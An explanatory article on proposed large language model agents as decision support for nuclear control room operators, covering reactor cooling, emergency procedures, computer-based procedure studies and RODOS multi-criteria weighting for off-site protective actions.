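# Large language model agents as decision support for operators in nuclear power plant emergencies

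## Emergencies in a nuclear control room and what a language model agent could do there

A small crew of licensed operators runs a nuclear power plant from its control room. When equipment fails, automatic systems can shut the reactor down within seconds. The crew then has to work out what went wrong and keep the fuel cool, mostly by following approved written emergency procedures. Engineers have long built computer aids for this work. In the mid-2020s, several research groups began to build such aids around large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. These groups include teams at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Some of their programs find a procedure or describe a fault. Others recommend actions to the operators or carry them out in a simulator.

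Almost all the results so far come from simulators or small sets of test questions. Their value depends partly on what people still have to do after the automatic systems have acted, which is determined by how a reactor gets rid of its heat.

### Cooling a pressurised water reactor

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive water through the hot core and into steam generators. There the water flows through many narrow tubes and heats a separate supply of water outside them, called feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the core's circuit, called the primary system, from boiling. The water in the two circuits doesn't mix as long as the tubes are intact, so the steam carries little or no radioactive material. According to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),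 each main coolant pump moves about 100,000 gallons a minute, and roughly a hundred support systems serve the two circuits.

A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser sets the primary pressure. Electric heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a spray of cooler water lowers it by condensing some of the steam. A fall in pressure can mean that the coolant has cooled and shrunk or that it is leaking, and telling these apart is a typical diagnostic task in the control room.

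If the pressure falls far enough, the protection system trips the reactor without any need for human judgement. A reactor trip, also called a scram in the NRC's *Scram* glossary entry, is a sudden shutdown, usually by control rods that quickly enter the core and stop the chain reaction. An operator can also trip the reactor by hand. In the design that Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* covers, a measurement that crosses its limit flips an electronic switch, which actuates relays in two separate sets of logic circuits. If enough relays actuate, the circuits open breakers, cutting the power that holds up the rods, which then drop. Full insertion takes two to four seconds, according to the reference article *SCRAM*.

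The trip stops fission, but the fission products keep decaying and give off enough heat to melt the fuel if it isn't cooled. This heat is about 7% of the reactor's former power just after shutdown, about 2% after an hour and 1% after a day, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts the starting figure at 6 to 7% and notes that 1% of a large reactor's output is 30 megawatts. That is enough to boil away roughly a tonne of water every minute and a half.

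So the crew has to keep water moving. After an ordinary trip, auxiliary pumps feed the steam generators, where the water boils, and the steam goes to the condenser or, if the condenser is unavailable, into the air. Natural circulation through the core is enough at this stage, even with the reactor coolant pumps stopped. Hours later, when pressure and temperature are low enough, the crew can switch to a residual heat removal system, which cools the primary water in its own heat exchanger. Pumps need electricity, and the NRC explains that on-site diesel generators can supply the emergency pumps if the grid fails.

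A leak requires *safety injection*, in which pumps force large amounts of cool water from a storage tank into the primary system. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. Some pumps work against high pressure, for small leaks, and others deliver large flows at low pressure, for big pipe breaks. Tanks pressurized with nitrogen also empty into the system when its pressure drops far enough, and they need no power. Once the storage tank runs dry, the plant has to draw the spilled water from the bottom of the containment building, cool it and pump it back into the primary system.

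Safety systems start automatically, but operators must complete the response. When a steam generator tube breaks, primary water leaks to the steam side, primary pressure falls, the reactor trips and injection starts, as designed. But injection also maintains the pressure that drives the leak. The crew must identify the generator with the broken tube, isolate it, cool the reactor through the intact generators, lower the primary pressure and then throttle the injection, in an order that always keeps enough water in the core. If the crew isolates the wrong generator, the leak continues and the reactor loses a good path for removing heat.

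### Who acts, and how soon

Regulators try to avoid relying on human action in the first minutes of an emergency. Guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Early initiation of safety systems*, uses a period of about 30 minutes from when a plant needs protective action. It sets out what ONR expects of any operator action within that period and of the support the operator has for it.

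The NRC's minimum crew for a single reactor at power is seven people: two senior reactor operators, two reactor operators, a shift technical adviser and two unlicensed floor operators who work out in the plant. Only one senior operator and one operator have to be in the control room. A senior operator acts as shift supervisor and directs the others. The technical adviser, who must be within ten minutes of the control room, is an engineer who helps the crew understand abnormal events. The adviser's work is closer than anyone else's in the building to what researchers now propose for a language model. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required every plant to have an adviser on duty by January 1980 and asked for a degree in science or engineering or the equivalent.

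At the start the crew has to do everything. The NRC's *Functional Criteria for Emergency Response Facilities* (1981) lists nine responsibilities in abnormal conditions, from diagnosing the fault to informing officials and recommending measures to protect the public, and gives all of them to the control room until help arrives. The help comes in two main parts. A *technical support centre* close to the control room brings together engineers and managers who analyse the accident and take over most outside communication. An *emergency operations facility* near the site estimates radiation doses and advises state and local authorities, who decide whether people nearby should shelter or leave. American plants grade emergencies in four classes, and the support centre must open from the second class, "alert", upwards. Even then the controls stay where they were: the 1981 criteria reserve every manipulation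 for the licensed operators in the control room. (The law behind that arrangement comes later.)

For planning, the NRC assumes that a major release of radioactivity could begin between half an hour and several hours after the onset of accident conditions. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Proposed Guidance*, a paper on emergency staffing, proposes that extra staff arrive in two waves, 60 and 90 minutes after the plant declares an alert, instead of the 30 and 60 minutes in the older guidance. NRC staff justified the longer wait with drills in which the people already on shift coped for the additional half hour. By these figures, a release could still begin before the first extra staff arrive in the fastest accidents, while the shift crew is working alone.

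### Language models, agents and tools

A *large language model* (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. An operator could tell it that pressure and water level are falling and get back a paragraph on possible causes, such as a leaking pipe, a broken steam generator tube, or too much cooling. It can also write a plan or a command in a fixed format. Software usually picks each piece of text partly by chance, so an LLM, unlike a plant protection circuit, can give different answers to the same question.

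An *LLM agent* is a program in which the model chooses one step at a time and receives the result of each before choosing the next. In *NuHF-Claw*, a design for an agent in digital control rooms, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) list the usual features of LLM agents: long-term memory, the use of outside tools, and a repeated loop of observing, assessing and acting. If an operator asks why pressure is falling, an agent might fetch the last ten minutes of readings, then the radiation level in each steam line, then the matching procedure, before writing its answer.

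It does so by *tool calls*, which are short pieces of text that name a function and its inputs, such as "read pressuriser pressure, last ten minutes" or "set feedwater valve to 1". Ordinary software carries them out. Designers choose what stands between the model's text and the valve, such as a list of allowed commands, a check against the procedure, or a person who presses a button. Several of the projects in later sections differ mostly in that choice.

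A general model has no particular reason to reproduce one plant's procedures correctly. The common remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which puts passages from a document store in front of the model before it answers. In the standard form, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meaning get similar vectors. It does the same with the question and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

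$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

where *q* stands for the question and *d* for a passage. The closest passages go into the model's input along with the question. An operator who asks what to do when feedwater has not come back would then get an answer based on the plant's own step for that case. Retrieval can also follow explicit links between documents. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, describe an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, BuildLink, that ties procedure steps to more than 600 reports of past incidents through the equipment they have in common. From a step about a feedwater valve, the operator can go straight to earlier failures of such valves.

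A *hallucination* is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the sources. In a control room it might be a procedure step that does not exist, or a real step with the wrong valve number. RAG makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, since the model may add to the passages it receives or the search may retrieve the wrong ones. Nuclear vocabulary creates many chances for such errors because, as the NRC warns trainees, the three main American vendors use different names for systems that do the same job. One vendor's "auxiliary feedwater" is "emergency feedwater" to the other two, and "accumulators" at one plant are "core flood tanks" at another. An answer that is correct for one plant can therefore name equipment that another plant does not have.

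### Seven roles and four stages of automation

Researchers have proposed such agents for very different jobs, which a scheme from human factors research puts in order. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split what a person does into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies these stages to the broken tube in steam generator B.

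| Stage | Role of the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Find documents | Bring up the tube-rupture procedure and reports of earlier ruptures |
| Acquiring and analysing, with the operator as the object | Watch the operator's workload | Flag that one operator has opened six screens in search of one reading |
| Analysing | Explain a diagnosis | Put into words why another program places the leak in B |
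| Analysing | Diagnose | Infer the leak in B from falling pressure and radiation in B's steam |
| Choosing | Recommend | Propose that the crew isolate B and cool the reactor through A |
| Choosing | Check a person's action | Warn that the operator is about to isolate A |
| Acting | Act after approval | Close B's valves once the supervisor agrees |

When an agent gathers information, the dangerous error is omission. A crew can see that a passage on the screen is irrelevant, but cannot easily tell that the search missed a caution two pages later or that the procedure is last year's version. A workload monitor can fail by staying silent when an operator is losing track of the situation or by interrupting one who is concentrating. The idea behind such a monitor predates language models. O'Hara and Higgins, in a review for the NRC, discuss *adaptive automation*, in which the machine takes on more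 or less of the work as conditions change, for example when an operator is overloaded or performing poorly.

The most serious error in analysis is identifying the wrong cause, especially one that fits most of the readings, because every later step depends on it. An agent that only explains another program's diagnosis carries less of this risk. However, it can give a convincing but false reason for a correct result, or make an uncertain result sound certain.

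A recommendation can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Cooling through generator A is correct, and cooling too fast or stopping the injection too early is not, so order, timing and amount all count. An agent that checks people's actions has to balance misses against false alarms, and here the arithmetic is awkward. Take a crew that gets one action in a hundred wrong and a checker that catches 95% of the wrong actions but also objects to 5% of the right ones. In 10,000 actions it raises 95 justified warnings and 495 unjustified ones. Only about one warning in six is worth heeding, and a busy crew will soon learn to ignore them all. (The figures are invented; the effect is general wherever errors are rare.)

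An error at the last stage changes the plant. A command can name the wrong valve or value, or arrive when conditions have changed since somebody approved it. Parasuraman and his co-authors also gave a ten-step scale of automation for decisions, and two neighbouring steps are important here. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the next, it waits a limited time and then goes ahead unless the person objects. If an operator is busy with something else and doesn't respond, the computer will therefore act at the second of these steps but not the first.

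### Where decision support ends

All seven roles count as *decision support* as long as a person makes the decision. Automatic protection differs because it involves no decision at the time. Engineers set the trip limits in advance, and the circuits always respond to a given measurement in the same way, whether or not anyone is in the room. The agents in the following sections do not interfere with automatic protection and deal only with the work that comes after it.

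The line between decision support and autonomous control is easier to cross. A program controls autonomously when it selects an action and executes it without a person's agreement. Park and colleagues describe their BuildLink as an "advisor" that presented evidence and left judgement and action to the operator, but the AI in their 2026 prototype as an "actor" that selects actions and changes the state of a simulator. Software checks each proposed action before the simulator receives it. They list a screen where a person could accept or refuse the actions as future work. By this definition, the prototype is autonomous control within set limits, tried on a simulator, and would become decision support if that screen were added.

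### The case for such agents and the main worry

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* that written emergency plans cover only what their writers foresaw, and that when several systems fail in some other way, operators can be overwhelmed just when they need to decide quickly. They also consider plans subjective because people write them, and they consider the established alternative, scoring options against weighted criteria, too slow and complicated for a sudden event. An LLM is trained on a great deal of technical text, so it could in principle quickly put together a response to a situation that appears in no plan. In their system, EvoTaskTree, one set of agents proposes the analysis and the operator's actions, and another set checks them.

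Regulators accept that operators sometimes need expert help. For plants licensed under a newer American rule, the NRC wants the staffing plan to show how engineering expertise will reach the shift crew in "a situation not covered by procedures or training". So far, its solution has been to make an engineer available. The staffing times above strengthen the case for more support, since a crew with nine responsibilities and no relief for an hour could use help with almost any of them.

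In *NuHF-Claw*, a later paper that shares five authors with EvoTaskTree, Xiao and colleagues call it an unacceptable threat that an LLM can produce operating steps that are plausible but wrong or unsafe. An LLM writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so the crew can't detect an error from the wording. Somebody has to compare the advice with the instruments and the procedure, which takes up the time the advice was supposed to save. Under pressure, people are inclined to skip that comparison, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Xiao and colleagues also warn that an agent free to execute its own decisions would breach defence in depth, the principle that a plant's safety should never depend on a single barrier, and would erode the operator's authority to decide.

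## Support by fixed rules: emergency procedures and computerised operator support

The emergency procedures in American control rooms took their present form as a result of the Three Mile Island accident. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps of the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. The primary pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

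The crew didn't know they had a leak. They also had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel, because in normal operation the vessel is always full. They judged the water level by the pressuriser, where it was high. In most leaks the pressuriser level falls along with the pressure. Here the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and as the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so the reading stayed high while the system as a whole was losing water.

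Safety injection had started automatically at about 1,000 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators were conditioned to keep the pressuriser at a specified level and feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no cushion of steam to soften changes in pressure. The operators cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. They also turned off the reactor coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate at the low pressure. Much of the core lay uncovered for long periods, and part of it melted. The Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

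The crew was following a rule to keep the pressuriser from filling up. The rule makes sense in a plant whose pipes and valves are tight, but nobody in the control room knew that this plant was leaking.

### From events to symptoms

Emergency procedures at the time were *event-oriented*: the crew decided which accident it was facing and then opened the procedure for that accident. A crew that hasn't recognised a loss of coolant has no reason to open the procedure for one. After 1979 the industry moved to *symptom-oriented* procedures, which start from what the instruments show. The NRC wrote the same idea into its requirements. In a draft review plan, the NRC (2002) asks plants that write their own guidelines to put the steps in an order that "allows mitigation without first having diagnosed the specific event". Another reason for such procedures, according to the International Atomic Energy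 Agency (IAEA), is that operators shouldn't have to rely on memorised responses in a complicated event.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early assessment of symptom-based procedures, concluded that they could work in theory but raised the concern that different accidents can share symptoms. These procedures therefore still require some diagnosis, though usually less of it and at a later stage.

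### A procedure step by step

Plants started from generic guidelines when they wrote their *emergency operating procedures* (EOPs), the approved texts that crews follow after a trip. *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1983), a generic guideline for Westinghouse reactors, has numbered gaps where each plant enters its own limits. By June 1984, the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had an EOP with the same title and nearly the same steps. Each page of Seabrook's *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984) has two columns. The left column lists an action and the response the crew should see, and the right column, under "response not obtained", lists what to do if they don't see it.

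In step 1 the crew verifies the trip by checking that the lights for fully inserted rods are lit, the trip breakers are open and the neutron count is falling. If the reactor hasn't tripped, they trip it by hand. If it still won't trip, they switch to a separate procedure for a reactor that keeps producing power. In step 4 they check whether safety injection has started. If it hasn't, they check five conditions listed in the right-hand column, any one of which requires it, such as a pressuriser pressure below 1,850 pounds per square inch and falling. If none is present, they move to a procedure for an ordinary trip.

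One of the five is low *subcooling*, the gap between the temperature of the coolant and the temperature at which it would boil at the present pressure:

$$\Delta T_{\text{sub}} = T_{\text{boil}}(p) - T_{\text{coolant}}$$

After a trip, Seabrook's crew expects the coolant temperature to settle at 557°F. That is nearly 100°F below the boiling point at normal operating pressure, but only about 10°F below it at 1,200 pounds per square inch. The crew needs both the temperature and the pressure to work out this margin, which indicates whether steam may be forming in the core.

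In step 20, the crew checks that the relief valves, the type that stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979, are closed. If one is open when the pressure is too low to justify it, they close it by hand. If it won't close, they shut a second valve in the same line, called a block valve, and if that fails too, they go to the procedure for loss of coolant. The crew diagnoses the fault only after this, in three steps. Uncontrolled loss of pressure in a steam generator points to a break on the steam side, radiation in the steam points to a broken tube, and radiation, pressure or water in the containment building points to a leak there. Each of these faults has its own recovery procedure.

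If all three checks come out normal, the crew asks in step 25 whether it may reduce injection. The conditions amount to one logical test:

$$(\Delta T_{\text{sub}}>30°\text{F})\ \wedge\ (F>470\ \vee\ L_{\text{SG}}>5\%)\ \wedge\ (p\ \text{steady or rising})\ \wedge\ (L_{\text{P}}>5\%)$$

Here *F* is the emergency feedwater flow to intact steam generators in gallons per minute, *L*<sub>SG</sub> the water level in at least one of them, *p* the primary pressure and *L*<sub>P</sub> the pressuriser level; ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The crew at Three Mile Island acted on the pressuriser level. Under the Seabrook rule, a full pressuriser would have met only one of the four conditions, and the crew would have had to keep the pumps on because the pressure was still falling through the open valve. The real advance over the older procedures is that the crew would not have needed to know about the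 valve.

If the crew finds nothing that directs it elsewhere, it eventually returns to step 19 and repeats the steps from there. The crew may then recognise an accident that it could not identify on the first pass.

Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant's *Functional Recovery Procedure* (2009) guides the response to an accident without requiring the crew to identify its cause. The crew at the Maryland plant uses it when no single diagnosis is possible, when no suitable procedure exists, or when the one they chose isn't working. It covers six *safety functions*, which the plant must maintain whatever has failed, in order of importance from control of the chain reaction to control of radiation outside the containment. For each function, a table lists several ways of achieving it, with the preferred one first. The shift technical adviser identifies which are still available and confirms them with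 the supervisor. A caution allows the crew to exceed the limits on pressuriser level to restore subcooling, which reverses operators' habit in 1979.

### Putting the procedure on a screen

With paper procedures, the operator has to find each reading, compare it with the limit, remember which branch applies and keep their place, often in more than one procedure at once. Limits can also change with conditions. In one Seabrook step, the lowest acceptable steam generator level rises from 5% to 35% when heat and steam in the containment may distort the instruments. *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1995 NRC report which found that trouble following paper procedures contributed to most of the events plants had to report.

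A *computer-based procedure* takes over some of this work. According to Park and colleagues, such systems can show relevant plant values beside the step, keep the operator's place automatically, evaluate conditions and sometimes provide controls. An industry standard, IEEE 1786, defines three types. Type I is essentially the paper text on a screen. Type II also shows live values and evaluates the logic of a step. At Seabrook's step 25, it could display a subcooling of 12°F, mark the condition as failed and point to step 27. The operator still controls the plant from a separate display. Type III includes controls in the procedure and can carry out sequences of steps automatically.

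Hall and colleagues compared the three types on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator. They randomly assigned each of 27 participants to one type. Twenty-five participants came from an intern programme at Idaho National Laboratory, and 19 of the 27 had no previous experience of nuclear operations. After a training video and three minutes' practice per scenario, each participant tried three times to start up the reactor and three times to diagnose a loss of feedwater and shut down safely. The main averages were as follows.

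| Measure | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Simulated revenue in start-up (dollars) | 35,072 | 124,141 | 85,608 |
| Actions taken after loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| Time taken after loss of feedwater (seconds) | 540 | 535 | 493 |
| Mental workload, both scenarios | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Situation awareness, both scenarios | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |

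Workload was clearly higher with Type I than with Type II or Type III. Type II users tripped the reactor least often overall, and in start-up they earned more than Type I users. They also rated their awareness of the situation higher than Type III users did, but only in start-up. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type II may be the "sweet spot", with the computer retrieving and comparing information and the person still operating the controls.

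That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that it holds in an emergency. Most of the advantage appeared when participants were starting up a healthy reactor. After the loss of feedwater, the only significant difference in the simulator logs was that Type I users took more actions than Type III users; the times did not differ significantly. The statistical tests also seem to have treated each trial as an independent observation (30 start-up trials from ten people, for example), which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant. Hall and colleagues call the results preliminary and want to repeat the experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator.

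Two NRC-linked projects studied computers that perform the steps of an emergency procedure, comparing a mode in which the computer waits for the operator's consent with one in which it goes ahead unless there is an exception. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that the more automated mode did not consistently lower workload and sometimes raised it, particularly on simpler tasks. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* tested student novices on a procedure for total loss of power. Their average rating of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100 when the computer no longer waited for consent, though they responded faster to a second task, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5. Operators may feel more hurried when they have to keep up with the computer than when they set the pace, even if they have less to do.

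### Systems that detect faults and check actions

A *computerised operator support system* (COSS) starts helping earlier than a computer-based procedure, which helps once the crew has opened the right text. It compares the plant's readings with those expected from a healthy plant, looks for a fault that would explain the difference, and proposes a response. For example, if more water is going into a circuit than is coming back and no tank is filling, the system can flag a leak before any single reading reaches its alarm limit, then bring up the steps for isolating it. PRO-AID, the Argonne tool described in a later section, makes this sort of diagnosis from the physics of the plant. Park and colleagues describe these systems as advisory from detection to recovery, with the final judgement and the controls left to the operator.

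*Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes a test in which two licensed crews of three from a large American utility used an Idaho National Laboratory prototype in a full-scale simulator. The prototype covered the chemical and volume control system, which adjusts the amount and chemistry of the primary water. The laboratory replaced part of the old control board with a large overview screen and touch displays, kept analogue instruments mainly for safety indications and controls, and could compare the result with the original board. The sessions revealed style problems, gave insights into how operators would use the system, and produced suggestions for the design of later ones. Six operators are enough to find a confusing display but far too few to establish whether a support system prevents errors, and a test on one auxiliary system has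 little bearing on a major accident.

A Korean group instead used computers to check the operator's actions. Ahn and Lee (2018), in *An Unsafe Acts Autodetection Process in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, started from the estimate that operators' errors contribute greatly to the probability of an accident. The later system of Ahn, Bae and colleagues (2022), described in *Operation validation system to prevent human errors in nuclear power plants*, has two filters. The first checks an action against the procedure. The second predicts how plant readings will develop and compares the effect on safety. The system warns the operator only if it predicts harm, so the group calls it a "concealed" assistant.

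The second filter addresses false alarms. In the previous section's invented example, only about one warning in six was worth heeding. Suppose a second check removed nine in ten of the unjustified warnings and kept 95% of the justified ones. About 90 justified and 50 unjustified warnings would remain, so nearly two in three would be worth heeding. The drawback is that both filters rely on neural networks, which learn from examples. Although the procedure supplies a fixed rule, the judgement that breaking it would do harm is a prediction and needs to be tested as one.

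### What fixed rules do well, and where they run out

Fixed rules are easy to test. Step 25 at Seabrook depends on five yes-or-no checks, which have 32 possible combinations of answers. An engineer can run all 32 through the software and confirm that exactly three allow the crew to reduce injection. The same readings give the same answer until the procedure is revised, and anyone who disputes the answer can check it against a numbered step in a dated, approved revision. Engineers cannot test every possible input to a language model, because the input can be any text.

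Testing of this kind confirms that the software applies the rule, but not that the rule suits the accident or that the readings are true. At Three Mile Island, a Type II procedure connected to the false valve signal would have marked step 20 as satisfied, and a crew might believe a green tick more readily than a small light on a panel. To guard against false readings, Calvert Cliffs tells its operators to use at least two independent indications where they exist, and Seabrook's crew later checks the pipe downstream of the relief valves, which should be cooler than 140°F, and the tank into which they discharge. If those readings are abnormal, the crew is instructed to "evaluate cause of abnormal conditions" and given five places to look, but has to work out the cause using its own judgement.

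Combined faults cause a different problem. The crew at Seabrook works through three diagnostic steps in a fixed order and leaves at the first match. If a steam line breaks and a tube in the same generator ruptures, the crew will go to the steam-line procedure first and depend on later checks to find the ruptured tube. Procedures based on safety functions work better here because the crew doesn't have to identify the accident. They also weaken the EvoTaskTree paper's criticism that written plans are no help when systems fail in unforeseen combinations. A crew can restore cooling without knowing why it was lost, as long as one of the listed methods still works. If none does, the Calvert Cliffs crew still has to select the last one on the list, even though it won't restore cooling. Regulators considered this kind of situation after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, when a task group of the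 OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD/NEA, 2014) reviewed accident guidelines, emergency equipment and the principles for making decisions in an emergency.

A fixed rule can handle a conflict poorly even when the procedure writers foresaw it. Cold water keeps the fuel safe, but a reactor vessel that cools quickly under high pressure may crack. At Calvert Cliffs, cooling the core takes priority over the pressure and temperature limits that protect the vessel if the two conflict. This gives the crew an immediate answer, which is almost certainly right when the core is close to boiling dry. But the ranking is the same whether the vessel is slightly or far outside its limits.

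## Support by weighted criteria: RODOS and off-site protective actions

*Multi-criteria decision-making* (MCDM) accounts for differences of degree by scoring each option on several criteria, weighting the scores and adding them up. In nuclear emergencies it is used mainly outside the plant, where authorities have to weigh the radiation dose an evacuation would prevent against its cost and disruption. Many European authorities use a program called RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support) to prepare such decisions. Its development began around 1990, after governments had responded inconsistently and confusingly to the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

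### From a release to a map

RODOS starts from the *source term*, an estimate of which radioactive substances escape, how much of each, and when. *JRodos* (2017), a description of the current version by its lead developer, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), presents an exercise at a fictional German plant. A radiation expert picks a source term from a library that resembles what is known about the accident. An operator enters the time of the release, and the program loads a 24-hour weather forecast. It then computes how the wind carries and dilutes the cloud and how much material settles on the ground, especially in rain.

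RODOS uses these concentrations to calculate the doses people would receive from the cloud, from the ground and from the air they breathe. It marks the areas where doses would exceed preset levels for three urgent measures: evacuation, sheltering indoors, and iodine tablets, which fill the thyroid gland with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine. It also recalculates the doses assuming people take these measures. Another module tracks the radioactive material through crops and livestock and marks where food would exceed contamination limits, so that authorities can restrict sales. Its results depend heavily on the season, because plants take up different amounts at different stages of growth.

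The whole run took about five minutes on a laptop. The accuracy of the result depends on the source term, however, which can be very uncertain. *RODOS and decision conferencing on early phase protective actions in Finland* (Hämäläinen, Sinkko and colleagues, 1998) gives experts' estimates for an imagined accident at Finland's Olkiluoto plant. Although the scenario specified how the containment had failed, the estimated share of the reactor's iodine that would escape ranged from 0.02% at the 5th percentile to 13% at the 95th, a factor of about 600.

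RODOS can also rank options by weighted criteria, but only in an add-on for the recovery phase, when authorities choose among many combinations of clean-up measures. KIT writes that using it is "not a task to be performed during an emergency". In the first hours, RODOS works more like the rule-based support described in the previous section. It marks an area for evacuation when the predicted dose exceeds a preset level, much as a procedure sends a crew to a particular step when subcooling is low.

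According to KIT's *JRODOS*, the system is used in more than 30 countries, and another ten are installing it. Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection runs it for the federal and state governments, and Switzerland has made it the primary tool for predicting the effects of a nuclear emergency, as Von Arx reports. In *Decision support issues in RODOS*, Ahlbrecht, Borodin and colleagues expected plant managers and local emergency planners to use it in the early hours of an emergency, and regional and national politicians and officials to use it later. Development continues, and the 2026 workshop programme of NERIS, a European network for nuclear emergency preparedness, includes talks on emergency zones around small reactors and on adding tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to the system.

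### Scores and weights

The usual MCDM formula gives each option *a* a total value

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(a),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the option's score on criterion *i*, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. Suppose an authority compares sheltering with evacuation on averted dose, cost and disruption. The numbers below are illustrative, and a high score for cost means that the option is cheap.

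| Option | Averted dose | Cost | Disruption | Total, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Evacuation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

With the first set of weights, sheltering scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.63 and ranks first. With the second, evacuation scores much higher than sheltering, although nothing about the accident has changed. If the weights of cost and disruption stay in a ratio of three to two, evacuation overtakes sheltering once the weight of averted dose exceeds about 0.55. An authority that can't choose between 0.5 and 0.6 for that weight therefore can't yet determine which action ranks first.

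A weight also means little without the range of outcomes it refers to. *Facilitated Workshop* (Sinkko, Ammann and colleagues, 2008), a guide from the Finnish radiation authority STUK, compares two choices. In one, the options avert up to 100 cancer cases at a cost of up to €1 million; in the other, they avert at most one case at a cost of up to €100 million. The same person, with the same values, would probably give cost little weight in the first choice and a good deal in the second. It is therefore more useful to ask whether going from the worst to the best health outcome among the options is worth more than going from the highest to the lowest cost than to ask how important health is compared with money.

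Adding up the scores also means that a good score on one criterion can make up for a terrible one on another. Some outcomes should rule out an option altogether, and the STUK guide treats exceeding the dose limits for emergency workers as one of them.

### How Finnish experts chose their weights

In October 1997, seven people met at STUK to recommend measures after an imagined accident at the Loviisa plant. They were three STUK employees, a retired STUK employee, two people from power companies and a psychologist, and they had complete information about the accident. Hämäläinen and colleagues gave them four strategies, which differed in the dose that would trigger each measure. The threshold for evacuation was 500 millisieverts in the "reluctant" strategy, 50 in the "medium" one and 5 (about two years of natural background radiation) in the "rigorous" one. RODOS supplied estimates of cancers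 and costs, and the group judged less tangible effects, such as anxiety and political damage.

Three participants then gave weights aloud in front of the others. One used SMARTER, a method that calculates the weights from a ranking of the criteria alone. The other two used SMART. They ranked the criteria by how important it was to improve from worst to best on each, gave the least important 10 points and scored the rest relative to it. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.

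| | No action | Reluctant | Medium | Rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People evacuated | 0 | 0 | 5,700 | 845,000 |
| Predicted cancer deaths | 563 | 551 | 431 | 21 |
| Total value, participant 1 | 0.337 | 0.446 | 0.536 | 0.610 |
| Total value, participant 2 | 0.472 | 0.559 | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| Total value, participant 3 | 0.271 | 0.390 | 0.448 | 0.612 |

Participant 2 split the weight equally between cancers and money, and the medium strategy ranked first. Participant 3 gave money no weight. For participants 1 and 3, the rigorous strategy ranked first. It would have meant evacuating most of Helsinki at about 10 million ecus (the ecu preceded the euro) for each cancer death averted, while international guidance at the time suggested at most 1.8 million. The group didn't discuss the results in depth, so it isn't known whether these two participants would have stood by them.

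Participant 2's result also depends heavily on the range of the cost scales. The published table of weights lists scales that run to 20,000 million ecus for direct costs and 10,000 million for lost production. But the published totals can be reproduced only with scales that end at 3,300 and 1,670 million, the costs of the rigorous strategy. On the longer scales, the same weights would have put the rigorous strategy first with about 0.9, against 0.68 for the medium one.

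A second meeting, in December, dealt with the Olkiluoto accident and its uncertain release. The group had about an hour to give its advice. This time it supplied weights in two ways, by SMART and by answering trade-off questions, such as how much it would pay to avert 320 cancers. Political cost got a weight of 0.26 by the first method and 0.50 by the second, but giving iodine tablets to about a million people ranked first with both. In the central estimate, this prevented no more cancers than giving tablets to 88,500 people. It ranked first mainly because of political cost, a criterion the participants had found hard to define. Sinkko and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Finnish meetings, later advised experts to leave political criteria out of their recommendations.

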